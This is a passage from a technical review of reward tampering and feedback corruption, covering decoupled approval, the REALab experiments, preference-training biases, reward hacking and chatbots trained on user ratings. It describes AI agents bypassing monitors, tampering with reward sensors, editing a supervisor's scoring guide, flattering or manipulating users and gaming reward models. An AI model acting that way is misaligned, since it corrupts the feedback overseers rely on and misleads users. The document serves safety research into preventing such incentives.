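Çağatan and Zhao did train smaller models on other grid worlds, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This method samples several attempts at a task, scores each as a whole, and makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely. Suppose a monitor blocks some of a coding agent's commands, and blocked attempts fail more often. An attempt that happens to bypass the monitor will tend to score higher, and GRPO will reinforce every step of it, including the bypass. In this respect GRPO resembles evolution strategies more than Q-learning. This is an inference from the update rule, and the pressure would depend on how often the model tries to bypass the monitor.

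A designer who has to use policy gradients could change the reward instead. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who reward agents both for doing well at a task and for varying how long they run, so that training doesn't favour longer runs over shorter ones. In grid worlds, the trained agents were nearly as useful as possible and showed almost no preference about how long they ran.

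## Collecting feedback on actions the system did not take

An action can corrupt its own score by changing the supervisor's opinions, or the software that records them, before the supervisor scores it. MONA doesn't prevent this within a single step, and neither does Q-learning's indifference to overrides, since Q-learning treats a corrupted score like any other reward. In *decoupled approval*, which Uesato and colleagues developed, the supervisor scores an action that the system chose independently of the one it carried out.

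### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014) proposes an agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action after long thought, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Arthur can learn from occasional ratings by Hugh, who can rate any action, including one that Arthur never took. Christiano expected that Arthur would not try to manipulate the ratings, because Arthur only picks the action that he predicts Hugh will rate highest.

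A follow-up essay, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, turns this into a training procedure. The system carries out most of its chosen actions without review. On about 1% of steps, a second learner can challenge the choice. A human operator then scores a description of the action, and the system chooses again. Because the scored action was not carried out, its effects can't have changed the score.

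*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) explains more generally why it helps to learn about an action or place from somewhere else. Suppose a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the reward for a place only while it is there, so all its evidence about the shower comes from the faulty reading. If corruption could take any form, the robot could not tell whether the false reading was the high one in the shower or the lower one for baking cakes. The paper proves that in that case every policy's worst-case loss, compared with the best policy for the true reward, is at least half the worst policy's.

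In *decoupled reinforcement learning*, a robot can also learn the reward of places it isn't in, for example from a person's careful evaluation. If at most q places corrupt what the robot observes there, a majority vote among views from more than 2q places gives the true reward. With three faulty places, seven views are enough, because at least four of them are correct and agree. One view from a place the designers have secured is also enough. This assumes that corruption depends on where the robot is when it asks, not on which place it asks about.

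Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, define a *corrupt-feedback Markov decision process*, which separates the action from the question. At each step the agent takes an action a in state s, which leads to state s′, and submits a query k. The supervisor's true feedback is δ(s, k), but the agent observes

$$\tilde d = c\big(s',\,k,\,\delta(s,k)\big)$$

where c is the corruption function. The action can corrupt the observed score only through s′, which includes the condition of the supervisor and of the recording equipment. A separate reward function, which nobody can tamper with, measures how well the agent really does, and training never uses it. The designer of the agent chooses what to ask. Ordinary reinforcement learning always asks about the action just taken, so k = a.

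### The algorithm and the proof

Decoupled approval draws the action and the query separately:

1. In state s, the system draws an action a from its current policy and carries it out.
2. It draws a query action k from the same policy, independently of a.
3. The supervisor scores k as a choice in state s, and the system receives the recorded score, which may be corrupt.
4. The update changes the probability of k according to that score. It doesn't credit or blame a.

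The policy-gradient version uses the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\;\tilde d$$

The supervisor's approval score already accounts for an action's later consequences, so training uses a discount factor of zero. Uesato and colleagues compare the method with showing every proposed action to a supervisor before carrying it out. That would also keep an action from corrupting its own score, but the system would have to wait for an answer at every step. When the action to be scored is drawn independently of the action taken, the supervisor can answer later.

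The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the recorded score whatever the question was, so that $\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$. The average update then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

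The corruption depends on a, and the algorithm draws k independently of a, which is why the second part is a product of two separate averages. Its last factor is zero, because the probabilities of all the queries always add up to 1:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s) = \nabla_\theta\sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Only the first part remains, which is the average update that training would make if nobody had tampered. Uesato and colleagues prove that this update never lowers true approval for a policy that mixes two fixed strategies. They don't prove that a neural network will reach the best policy, but ordinary policy gradients don't guarantee this either.

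The method works even if the supervisor doesn't recognise tampering. A supervisor who has never heard of a certain trick will score it by how useful it looks, and the method neither raises nor lowers that score. If the trick looks as useful as honest work, training doesn't favour either one.

### A worked example

The earlier choice was between an honest action, here called working, which has an approval of 1, and tampering, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the recorded score. Under coupled feedback, the supervisor scores the action just taken, so the recorded score is 1 for working and 10 for tampering.

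With decoupled feedback there are four combinations.

| Carried out | Asked about | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 1 |
| Working | Tampering | 0 |
| Tampering | Working | 11 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 |

If the system takes each action half the time, recorded approval averages (1 + 11)/2 = 6 for questions about working and (0 + 10)/2 = 5 for questions about tampering. The difference of 1 equals the difference in true approval. For any probability p of tampering, the averages are 1 + 10p and 10p, which still differ by 1.

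On average, decoupled updates push away from tampering only one-ninth as hard as coupled updates push towards it. Individual updates are also still noisy. When the system happens to tamper and ask about tampering at the same step, the recorded 10 makes tampering more likely, and training relies on other steps to outweigh this.

The method can help even if the bonus isn't exactly additive. Suppose tampering instead fixes the recorded score at 10 for that step, whatever the supervisor answers. The recorded scores then average 10p + (1 − p) for questions about working and 10p for questions about tampering, so working leads by 1 − p. This lead shrinks as the system tampers more often, and it would disappear if tampering fixed the score permanently.

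### When the bonus depends on the question

Decoupling can fail if an action raises only its own score. Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandising*. For instance, an assistant might add a rule to the supervisor's scoring guide that editing the guide is good.

Suppose the added 10 applies only to questions about tampering, on steps where the system also tampers. The recorded feedback for questions about working is then always 1. If the system tampers with probability p, the recorded feedback for questions about tampering is 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, for an average of 10p. The method fails once the system tampers more than 10% of the time, because tampering then has the higher average.

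Training pushes the tampering rate away from this threshold, whichever side it starts on. At 5%, tampering averages 0.5, so training makes it rarer and its average falls further. At 20%, it averages 2, so training makes it more common and its average rises. The outcome therefore depends largely on how often the system tampers at the start. It also depends on the size of the bonus, since a bonus of 1,000 would lower the threshold to 0.1%. With coupled feedback, no starting rate is safe in this example, because tampering records 10 against 1 however rare it is. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval could keep some of its guarantees as long as self-aggrandising actions are unlikely enough, but they leave the proof to later work.

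A worse case is an action whose description corrupts the supervisor. If asking about tampering is enough to add 10, decoupled feedback records 1 for working and 10 for tampering, the same as coupled feedback. Christiano's procedure has this weakness too. *Concrete approval-directed agents* makes it a condition of success that the system can't find actions that compromise the operator's judgement or software when the operator only looks at them. The essay suggests that other AI systems could help the operator check proposals, but says it is unclear how well this would work once the systems are much more intelligent than their users.

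### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Uncorrected Q-learning usually settled on tampering in this example because the two draws are independent only for a given policy, and the policy changes during training. Statisticians call this confounding, because the policy affects both tampering and questions about tampering.

Suppose both estimates are close to 5, tampering is slightly ahead, and the system tampers, and asks about tampering, on 95% of steps. The average recorded score is 10.5 for working and 9.5 for tampering. The estimate for working is updated on 5% of steps, so its average upward movement per step is proportional to 0.05 × 5.5 = 0.275. For tampering it is 0.95 × 4.5 = 4.275, so the estimate for tampering pulls further ahead even though its recorded scores are lower.

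The correction, known as *importance sampling*, gives rare questions larger steps:

$$\eta_t(s,k) = \frac{\eta_0}{M_t(s)\,\pi_K(k\mid s)}$$

In this formula, $\eta_0$ is the initial step size, $M_t(s)$ counts visits to the state, and $\pi_K$ is the policy that picks the queries. In the example, a question about working now moves its estimate 19 times as far as an equally surprising question about tampering. The average movements become proportional to 5.5 and 4.5, so working gains relative to tampering. Policy gradients need no separate correction because the gradient of log π(k) is the gradient of π(k) divided by π(k), which already gives rare queries larger updates.

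With the correction, Uesato and colleagues prove that the difference between any two estimates converges to the difference in true approval. The estimates may all be too high, but they end up ranking the actions correctly. Without the correction, what the system learns depends heavily on the initial estimates. When the researchers set these to 0 for working and −1 for tampering, the uncorrected version often learned to work, because it rarely tampered to begin with.

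The policy-gradient version also did well in small tests. In 95 of 100 runs on this two-action problem, it favoured the working action on more than four-fifths of steps, and the coupled version never did. Uesato and colleagues then generated 1,000 random problems, each with ten states, four actions and corruptions larger than the rewards. They counted a run as a success if the agent earned over 80% of the true reward earned by the agent that supplied the approval scores. Decoupled policy gradients succeeded on every problem and coupled ones on 35%. All these problems satisfied the assumption that corruption is the same for every query.

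### The REALab experiment

REALab is a simulated 3D world in which agents can physically disturb their own feedback. It stores each score as the distance between two blocks that lie in the same rooms as the task, whereas most simulators deliver rewards through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can reach. Pushing the offset block distorts the current reading, and pushing the base block also distorts all later ones.

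In the main task, a large room contains small apples worth 1 point each, and standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. A neural network stood in for the human supervisor. It had learned the long-term value of actions from secure rewards, and it scored each queried action by its value minus the average value of the available actions, without accounting for tampering.

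Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as involving tampering if the score written to the blocks differed at any point by more than 10 from the score the agent read from them. Most agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, and the figures come from 5,000 test episodes per trained model.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
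| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate at which agents knock into them while collecting apples. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from failing to avoid disturbing the equipment, and recommend comparing each agent with a baseline. Decoupled policy gradients matched this baseline, but decoupled Q-learning stayed above it, possibly because the correction works less well with neural networks.

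The reported results average only two random seeds. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between seeds, except for standard reinforcement learning, where they varied by 20% across three seeds. The drops from 26% to 12% and from 18% to 6% are much larger than the 3% variation. Returns varied by as much as one point between seeds, so the difference in return between the two policy-gradient agents is not clearly larger than the variation between seeds.

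The blocks also suit the theory because they mostly let an agent shift its scores by a constant amount. An agent can't, for example, use them to permanently raise the score of one particular action. Uesato and colleagues say that REALab doesn't satisfy their assumption exactly, but it still provides little test of self-aggrandising actions. Kumar and colleagues consider REALab a valid but incomplete test, because it offers far fewer ways to tamper than the real world does. An agent could also complete the tasks without noticing the blocks, and the researchers had to place the blocks close enough to the apples for agents to discover tampering.

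Agents that learned by imitating a demonstrator earned between a quarter and a half of their usual return when the demonstrated actions were conveyed through the blocks. Random bumps often shifted the readings for a whole episode. A constant shift doesn't change which action has the highest approval, but it changed the number for a demonstrated action into the number for a different action.

### What myopia did and what decoupling added

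Among the Q-learning agents, most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling. Replacing long-horizon reward with myopic approval cut tampering from 78% to 26%, and corrected decoupling cut it by another 14 points. Switching to myopic approval changed both the horizon and the content of the feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The table has no standard policy-gradient agent for comparison, but decoupling reduced tampering by 12 points in the policy-gradient agents, bringing it down to the baseline.

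The agents' behaviour fits the two mechanisms. The standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. The myopic approval agent gathered apples and didn't seek out blocks, but when its route took it past one, it picked the block up or threw it because doing so raised the score for that step. The decoupled Q-learning agent walked past the blocks.

Myopia alone may therefore be enough if opportunities to tamper are far from the route that the supervisor approves of. On a second task, collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones, all the approval agents tampered in only 1–3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for standard reinforcement learning. The simulated supervisor itself had learned to avoid tampering on that task, so its scores steered agents away from the blocks. When its scores did not take tampering into account, agents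 trained on them tampered often.

Decoupling matters more when actions are high-level. Uesato and colleagues expect real supervisors to approve actions of this kind, such as an instruction to another program, because people can't sensibly judge individual motor commands. One such action could set off a long sequence that ends in tampering, and training with a one-step horizon would still credit the action with the result.

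If training penalises only the tampering that a detector notices, it still rewards any form of tampering that the detector misses, so Uesato and colleagues suggest using detectors alongside decoupling. Using the framework of path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues treat the scoring process as a delicate state and decoupling as a change to the training environment that removes the incentive to control that state.

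### Judging actions nobody took

A supervisor can watch what happens after an executed action but has to imagine what would happen after a queried one. The proofs assume that the supervisor imagines this accurately, and in the REALab experiments the supervisor was a network that had already mastered the task.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) shows how such predictions can deteriorate. The researchers trained a language model using predicted rewards for its proposals, then checked the predictions by carrying out four proposals in each of 60 held-out situations. With a fixed judge, the share of reinforced proposals that were below average for their group rose from 18% after 16 training steps to 46% after 64 and 55% after 128, as the model's proposals changed. With a judge updated during training, the share was between 30% and 36% at the same points. A supervisor of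 a decoupled system would face the same difficulty, although the study wasn't about tampering. Updating the judge on observed results would help, but if the system can corrupt those results, the corruption could get back into the scores.

The right score can also depend on what the agent will do next. For example, a shortcut along a cliff is a good choice for an agent that never slips but a bad one for a beginner. The simulated supervisor scored actions as though the agent would act perfectly afterwards. Uesato and colleagues say that approval should ideally reflect the agent's current ability, but people may find it unnatural to keep adjusting their scores as the agent improves.

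People also could not feasibly score 100 million steps. Uesato and colleagues cite other approval-based systems that learned the Atari game Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from under 15 minutes of human feedback, partly because they also learned from unscored experience. Those systems used coupled feedback, which is easier to give.

### Language models

No published experiment appears to have tested the separation of query and action on a language model. The nearest work is *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022), which compares scoring a model's reasoning steps with scoring only its final answer. It describes decoupling queries from actions as a particularly pure form of process-based feedback, because the score then doesn't depend directly on outcomes. Its experiments don't include this decoupling or give the model any opportunity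 to tamper with its feedback. The two kinds of feedback also tend to agree in mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. Uesato et al. expect them to diverge where manipulation can raise ratings.

A developer could try decoupling on a coding agent by sampling two commands from the same policy, running one, and having a judge score the other. Because the scored command is never run, the usual reward for coding agents, whether the finished program passes its tests, would be unavailable. Running the scored command in a separate copy of the environment would produce a test result, but the command could tamper with the tests in that copy. The score would then depend on outcomes again, as it did in the MONA experiments when a frozen model finished the task.

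Chatbots pose a difficulty because their actions are text. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on "Love" reactions, which users of its chatbot gave to about 0.1% of messages. This feedback is coupled, because people react to the reply they received. A decoupled version would ask them about a reply they hadn't received. If the reply they received had put them in a good mood, they might score any alternative more generously, but that effect would cancel out. However, they would have to read the alternative to score it, so a flattering or misleading one could still raise its own score.

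*Alignment Tampering* describes a related problem in training on human preferences. Developers build the comparisons from the model's own responses, and each comparison records which response a person preferred but not why. If a model's biased responses are also its better ones, training can strengthen the bias along with the quality. The distortion is in the response the person judges, so an independent draw wouldn't remove it. Counterfactual oracles avoid this kind of influence by scoring only answers that nobody read, but this works only if someone can check the outcome without reading the answer.

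For agents that run commands, *Signed RL Environments* (2026) proposes securing the reward instead. The agent can edit a test run or report a check it never made, and a judge who reads the transcript is reading what the agent wrote. Its system therefore checks each requirement against evidence the agent can't write, and gives a reward of 1 only if every requirement passes. An agent that replaces a leaked key, for example, gets no reward if it opened other services' secrets along the way. Where this works, tampering adds nothing to the score, so there is no corruption to cancel. The task's requirements must leave a trustworthy record, which rules out rewards based on a user's opinion of an answer.

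## Offline and online data when the model writes its own training examples

An offline method trains on a fixed dataset, but the model being trained may have written that data itself. Developers often sample thousands of answers from a model, have people or another model compare them, and then train the original model on the comparisons. The model's outputs during training can't change that dataset, even though it wrote all the answers in it earlier.

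| Arrangement | What the current policy can affect | What an update can reward |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating fixed human text | Only its own predictions | Matching the text |
| Preference training on other models' answers | Only its own predictions | Any feature that tends to go with being chosen |
| Preference training on answers sampled beforehand from the same model | Only its own predictions, though its starting version wrote every answer | The same, for features the model already produces |
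| Repeated rounds of sampling, labelling and training | Its next answers, and through them the labels and later reward models | The same in each round; effects on later rounds only if an extra term or a selection step credits them |

### Imitation

A model trained to imitate fixed human text learns to predict each word from the words before it, which it can't change, as in other supervised learning on fixed data. When the trained model generates text, it predicts each word from its own earlier words. These can include mistakes that the human text never contained, and one mistake can lead to others.

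In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) had a small "student" model write its own answers during training. At each point in an answer, a larger "teacher" model assigned a probability to every possible next word, and the student learned to match those probabilities. Averaged over students of different sizes, the improvement was 2.1 times that from ordinary distillation on summarising, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic.

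The student now influences its own inputs, so it could reduce its error by writing text on which the teacher is easy to match. The update doesn't reward this, because Agarwal and colleagues treat each sampled answer as fixed and adjust only the student's predictions at each position in it. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the same practice in current methods.

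Suppose a teacher model begins half its answers with a plain opening and half with an elaborate one. The student's remaining error on the next word is 0.1 after the plain opening and 0.5 after the elaborate one, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. On-policy distillation teaches the student to use each opening half the time. If training also credited the student for how its choice of opening affects later error, the student would minimize total error by using the plain opening about 60% of the time. Adding that credit would therefore give the student an incentive to favor text that makes the teacher easier to imitate, which it otherwise lacks.

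### Learning from preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt x, where a judge chose one answer, $y_c$, and rejected the other, $y_r$. It minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{ref}$ is a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ converts any number into a probability. A larger β keeps the trained policy closer to the reference. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the formula does not depend on who wrote either answer.

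When other models wrote the answers, the current policy can't affect the answers or the labels, but it can still learn how to sway a judge. If flattering answers won most of the comparisons, DPO makes the policy more likely to flatter, even though the policy wrote none of those answers.

Another model's text may also pass on traits that no filter catches. In a 2025 experiment by Cloud and co-authors, a model told to love cats continued lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists sometimes came to favour cats too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that in open models this depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the network and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. With one size of add-on, a model trained on numbers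 from a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. Traits therefore seem to spread unreliably this way, and training does not reward the first model for spreading them.

The third arrangement is also often called "offline DPO". In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled all the answers for their offline condition from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then trained that same model on them. A reviewer who reads "offline" in a training report therefore still needs to ask which model wrote the answers.

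### Refreshing the model that writes the answers

Lanchantin and colleagues treat offline and online training as two ends of one scale. A copy of the model writes the answers, and it receives the latest parameters after every s updates. In fully online training s is 1, while in offline training the copy never receives new parameters.

| DPO training | Accuracy on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
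|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Refresh every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Refresh every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Math500 is a set of mathematics problems, and AlpacaEval tests how well a model follows instructions, here with GPT-4 as the judge. Refreshing every ten updates brought most of the benefit of fully online training. The reason online data help is less clear. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that neither the coverage nor the quality of offline data alone could explain the gap between online and offline training. Models trained offline were better than those trained online at telling good answers from bad ones, but worse at writing good ones.

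Online data also gave the policy more opportunity to exploit the scorer. In the instruction-following runs, the reward model that scored answers favoured long ones, though nobody had designed it to, and answers grew longer as online and semi-online training went on. Lanchantin and colleagues responded by correcting for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep. Offline training might not have prevented the problem, since earlier studies had found that it also tends to lengthen answers.

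Refreshing the pairs lets the policy affect its later training data, but standard online DPO gives it no credit for doing so. Each update treats the latest pairs as fixed, as plain retraining does. GRPO credits an answer for its own score, but not for any effect on later answers or on the next reward model.

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, consider it a defect that most online methods ignore how the policy shapes its own data, and they add the missing credit. Let F be the log-probability that the model gives to the judge's actual choice. The slope of their objective is

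$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta F\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[F\,\nabla_\theta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is ordinary DPO. The second accounts for the policy's effect on which pairs it writes, just as the gradient of performative risk accounts for a model's effect on its data. This second term favours pairs whose winner the policy can already predict. Ding and colleagues consider this helpful exploration because they expect it to produce more varied answers. But the same term would also favour answers that influence the judge in ways that make its choices easier to predict.

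In some versions of SAIL, the model also supplies part of the labels, which adds a third term. On average, that term makes the model more confident in its own labels. When Ding and colleagues trained a small model with only this term added, the margin by which it separated chosen from rejected answers grew by 0.45, compared with 0.03 for the versions that wrote new answers. But its win rate improved by only 3.9%, compared with more than 11% for those versions. They suspect it overfitted to the existing answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, added a penalty to SAIL's objective that let them prove training converges.

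### When better answers carry a bias

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that its biased answers were also its better ones. When a prompt contained the words "can you", about half the model's answers were helpful, safe and full of the word "AI". The other half didn't mention AI and were unhelpful or harmful by design.

They then followed the usual procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers in a pair. Only the chosen answer was biased in 41.21% of pairs, and only the rejected one in 0.12%. Twenty human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time,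 so the judges weren't favouring the word itself.

The labels didn't show why an answer had won, so the reward model trained on these pairs learned to favour the word "AI" too. It gave the higher score to the version with "AI" in 76.9% of matched comparisons. Training against it with PPO raised the share of biased answers from 0.194 to 1.00. DPO, which trained on the fixed pairs without a separate reward model, had the same result. Best-of-16 sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of sixteen answers without changing any parameters, raised the share from 0.20 to 0.60.

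The share of biased answers still rose with the number of samples when Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models trained by other researchers. All four preferred the answer without "AI" in matched comparisons, but this model's biased answers really were better, so they scored higher.

The biased dataset could also affect models that had no such link between bias and quality. Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on it, then used them to train two ordinary models with PPO. The share of biased answers rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The bias can therefore grow through the policy's own answers or through the labels, and replacing the reward model prevents only growth through the labels.

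Removing the link between bias and quality stopped the effect. When biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, best-of-16 sampling did not increase the bias. In this setting, 5.74% of pairs had a biased chosen answer and an unbiased rejected one, while 9.21% had the reverse. When biased answers were slightly better, the effect returned, and the share of biased answers rose from 11.0% to 33.2%.

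Despite the paper's title, this isn't tampering in the sense used in earlier sections. The judges gave their honest opinions, the software recorded them correctly, and no update credited the model for skewing the dataset. Training reinforced the word "AI" because it appeared in good answers, and would have reinforced any other habit that accompanied them.

The researchers planted the link between bias and quality, so the experiment shows that the channel exists and can be strong. It doesn't measure how often ordinary models have such a link, which Hahm and colleagues leave open. The planted gap was also extreme, since most of the competing answers were bad by design.

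### What more rounds change

Collecting new comparisons can correct a reward model where the policy has learned to exploit it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that this exploitation decreased over successive rounds, but the improvement levelled off after about three.

Hahm and colleagues ran five rounds of training on their planted bias. In each round, they sampled new answers from the best model so far, added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model, and restarted the policy from its original parameters. The bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then both answers contained "AI" in 64.52% of pairs, up from 3.12%, and such pairs do not train a reward model to favour the word. But the quality of the answers also improved more slowly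 in the fifth round, so the slowdown was not specific to the bias.

More rounds of training can also spread a habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's goblin metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward tended to score answers mentioning goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

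During training, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the Nerdy prompt, though the reward applied only to answers with it. OpenAI also found many examples containing these creatures in the supervised data for a later model, GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a reward favours a habit, the habit appears in more of the model's outputs, and developers reuse those outputs as examples to imitate. The last step is plain imitation of fixed data, but those data contain a habit that an earlier reward produced.

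This case arose naturally, but it also differs from the planted one because the reward itself favoured the creatures. OpenAI doesn't separate the spread caused by reusing outputs from the spread caused by reinforcement learning generalising beyond the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

### Offline training followed by online training

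Developers often train a model offline first, then continue training it online against a reward model. One argument for a cautious offline stage is that the model then starts online training from familiar text, where the reward model is more reliable. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, then trained each version online on school mathematics problems. They used three small reward models to supply the score and checked the answers separately.

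| β in offline training | Reward-hacking damage online | Disagreement between reward models | Distance from the reward models' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 | about 0.175 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 | in between |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 | about 0.163 |

The paper gives conflicting explanations for the damage. Its conclusion and one diagram caption attribute it to cautious training pushing answers away from the reward models' data. But the measured distance from that data fell slightly as β rose, and the abstract and the section on distance agree with this, so the conclusion's explanation is wrong for this experiment. The other proposed cause, that a higher β makes the policy's answers less varied, is also weak. The measured randomness of the policy's word choices was almost the same at all three settings, and the paper's proof implies that it should rise with β.

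The damage figures have problems too. At each step, Sahoo and colleagues divide the reward models' score and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtract the second from the first, and add up only the positive differences:

$$G_t=\frac{\bar r^{\,proxy}_t}{|\bar r^{\,proxy}_0|+\varepsilon}-\frac{\bar r^{\,true}_t}{|\bar r^{\,true}_0|+\varepsilon}$$

The difference was negative for most of training, which means that true accuracy had grown more than the reward models' score, relative to where each began. At the lowest β it reached −3 million, likely because the first accuracy check found no correct answers. The formula would then divide by ε, about 0.0000001, so a later accuracy of 36% would produce a difference of that size. If so, the least cautious model may have the lowest damage figure partly because of how the formula handles a starting accuracy of zero.

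The online stage also differed between the three models, because its penalty for moving away from the starting policy increased with β. With only three values of β and one damage figure for each, the study is weak evidence that caution causes reward hacking. Still, it is a reason to test a cautiously trained model again once online training begins.

### What freezing the data protects against

Freezing the data stops the current policy from changing its labels, its raters or its later training examples while it trains. It doesn't remove habits or biases already in the data, or stop a policy from learning to influence people after training.

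In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) demonstrated the last of these with a two-player cooking game. They trained an agent on recorded games between people, using a form of Q-learning that penalises actions missing from the data. In one task, the agent earned double points if its human partner delivered the soup. When paired with real people, the agent put a plate on the counter beside its partner, who then stopped what they were doing and served the soup.

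Nobody in the recorded games had used this strategy, but some players had put plates down by mistake, and others had picked up a plate that happened to be nearby. Q-learning can combine these two steps. If serving from a nearby plate earns 20 points and γ = 0.9, then putting a plate there is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 points, ignoring any delay in between, even if the player who did it in the recording earned nothing.

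Hong and colleagues intended the agent to influence its partner, and the influence helped both players, but they warn that the same ability could do harm with the wrong objective. In a second experiment, agents learned to block a partner's way to the onions so that the partner would choose more valuable tomatoes. When the researchers replaced the person with a program that always fetched onions, the training methods scored about the same, which suggests that the best agent's advantage came from changing what people did.

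Agents that imitated the recorded players did worse. Imitation can copy any influence the players had on each other, but it doesn't assign value to an action for its effect on what a partner does next. Q-learning with γ = 0 wouldn't either, because the points arrive only after the partner has picked up the plate.

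## Language models trained on ratings from their users

When developers train a chatbot on its users' ratings, the person who reads a reply also supplies the reward for it. The model often has information about that person, from the conversation or from stored notes on earlier ones, so it can learn what pleases each kind of user. In ordinary preference training, the model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate its replies, so it can learn only what pleases them on average.

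Training on user ratings can push a model toward sycophancy, even with a one-step horizon. Suppose a man who is trying to quit smoking asks whether one cigarette would hurt. If he gives a thumbs-up to a reply that permits it and a thumbs-down to one that warns against it, training makes permission more likely.

A model faces pressure to change the user over many conversations only if the algorithm, or a later round of model selection, also credits a reply with ratings from later conversations. Training could then reward a reply that makes a user distrust his doctor, if this makes him easier to please next month.

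### Four settings with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users in four settings:

- *Therapy talk.* A user describes a temptation, such as drug use or theft, and wants encouragement. The chatbot replies once.
- *Political questions.* A user asks for the chatbot's opinion in words that hint at their own. The chatbot replies once.
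- *Booking assistance.* The chatbot tries to book a ticket or a table, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Conversations last up to two turns.
- *Action advice.* A user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time. After the chatbot's reply, the simulator decides whether they do it. Users who go ahead enjoy it and tend to rate the next reply higher.

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Another copy of the model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in action advice, where GPT-4o-mini did both.

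The training method was Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single examples labelled good or bad. This suits thumbs ratings, since a user normally sees one reply and not a pair. Each round had four steps:

1. The current model held 160 conversations.
2. The researchers kept the ten with the highest average rating and the ten with the lowest.
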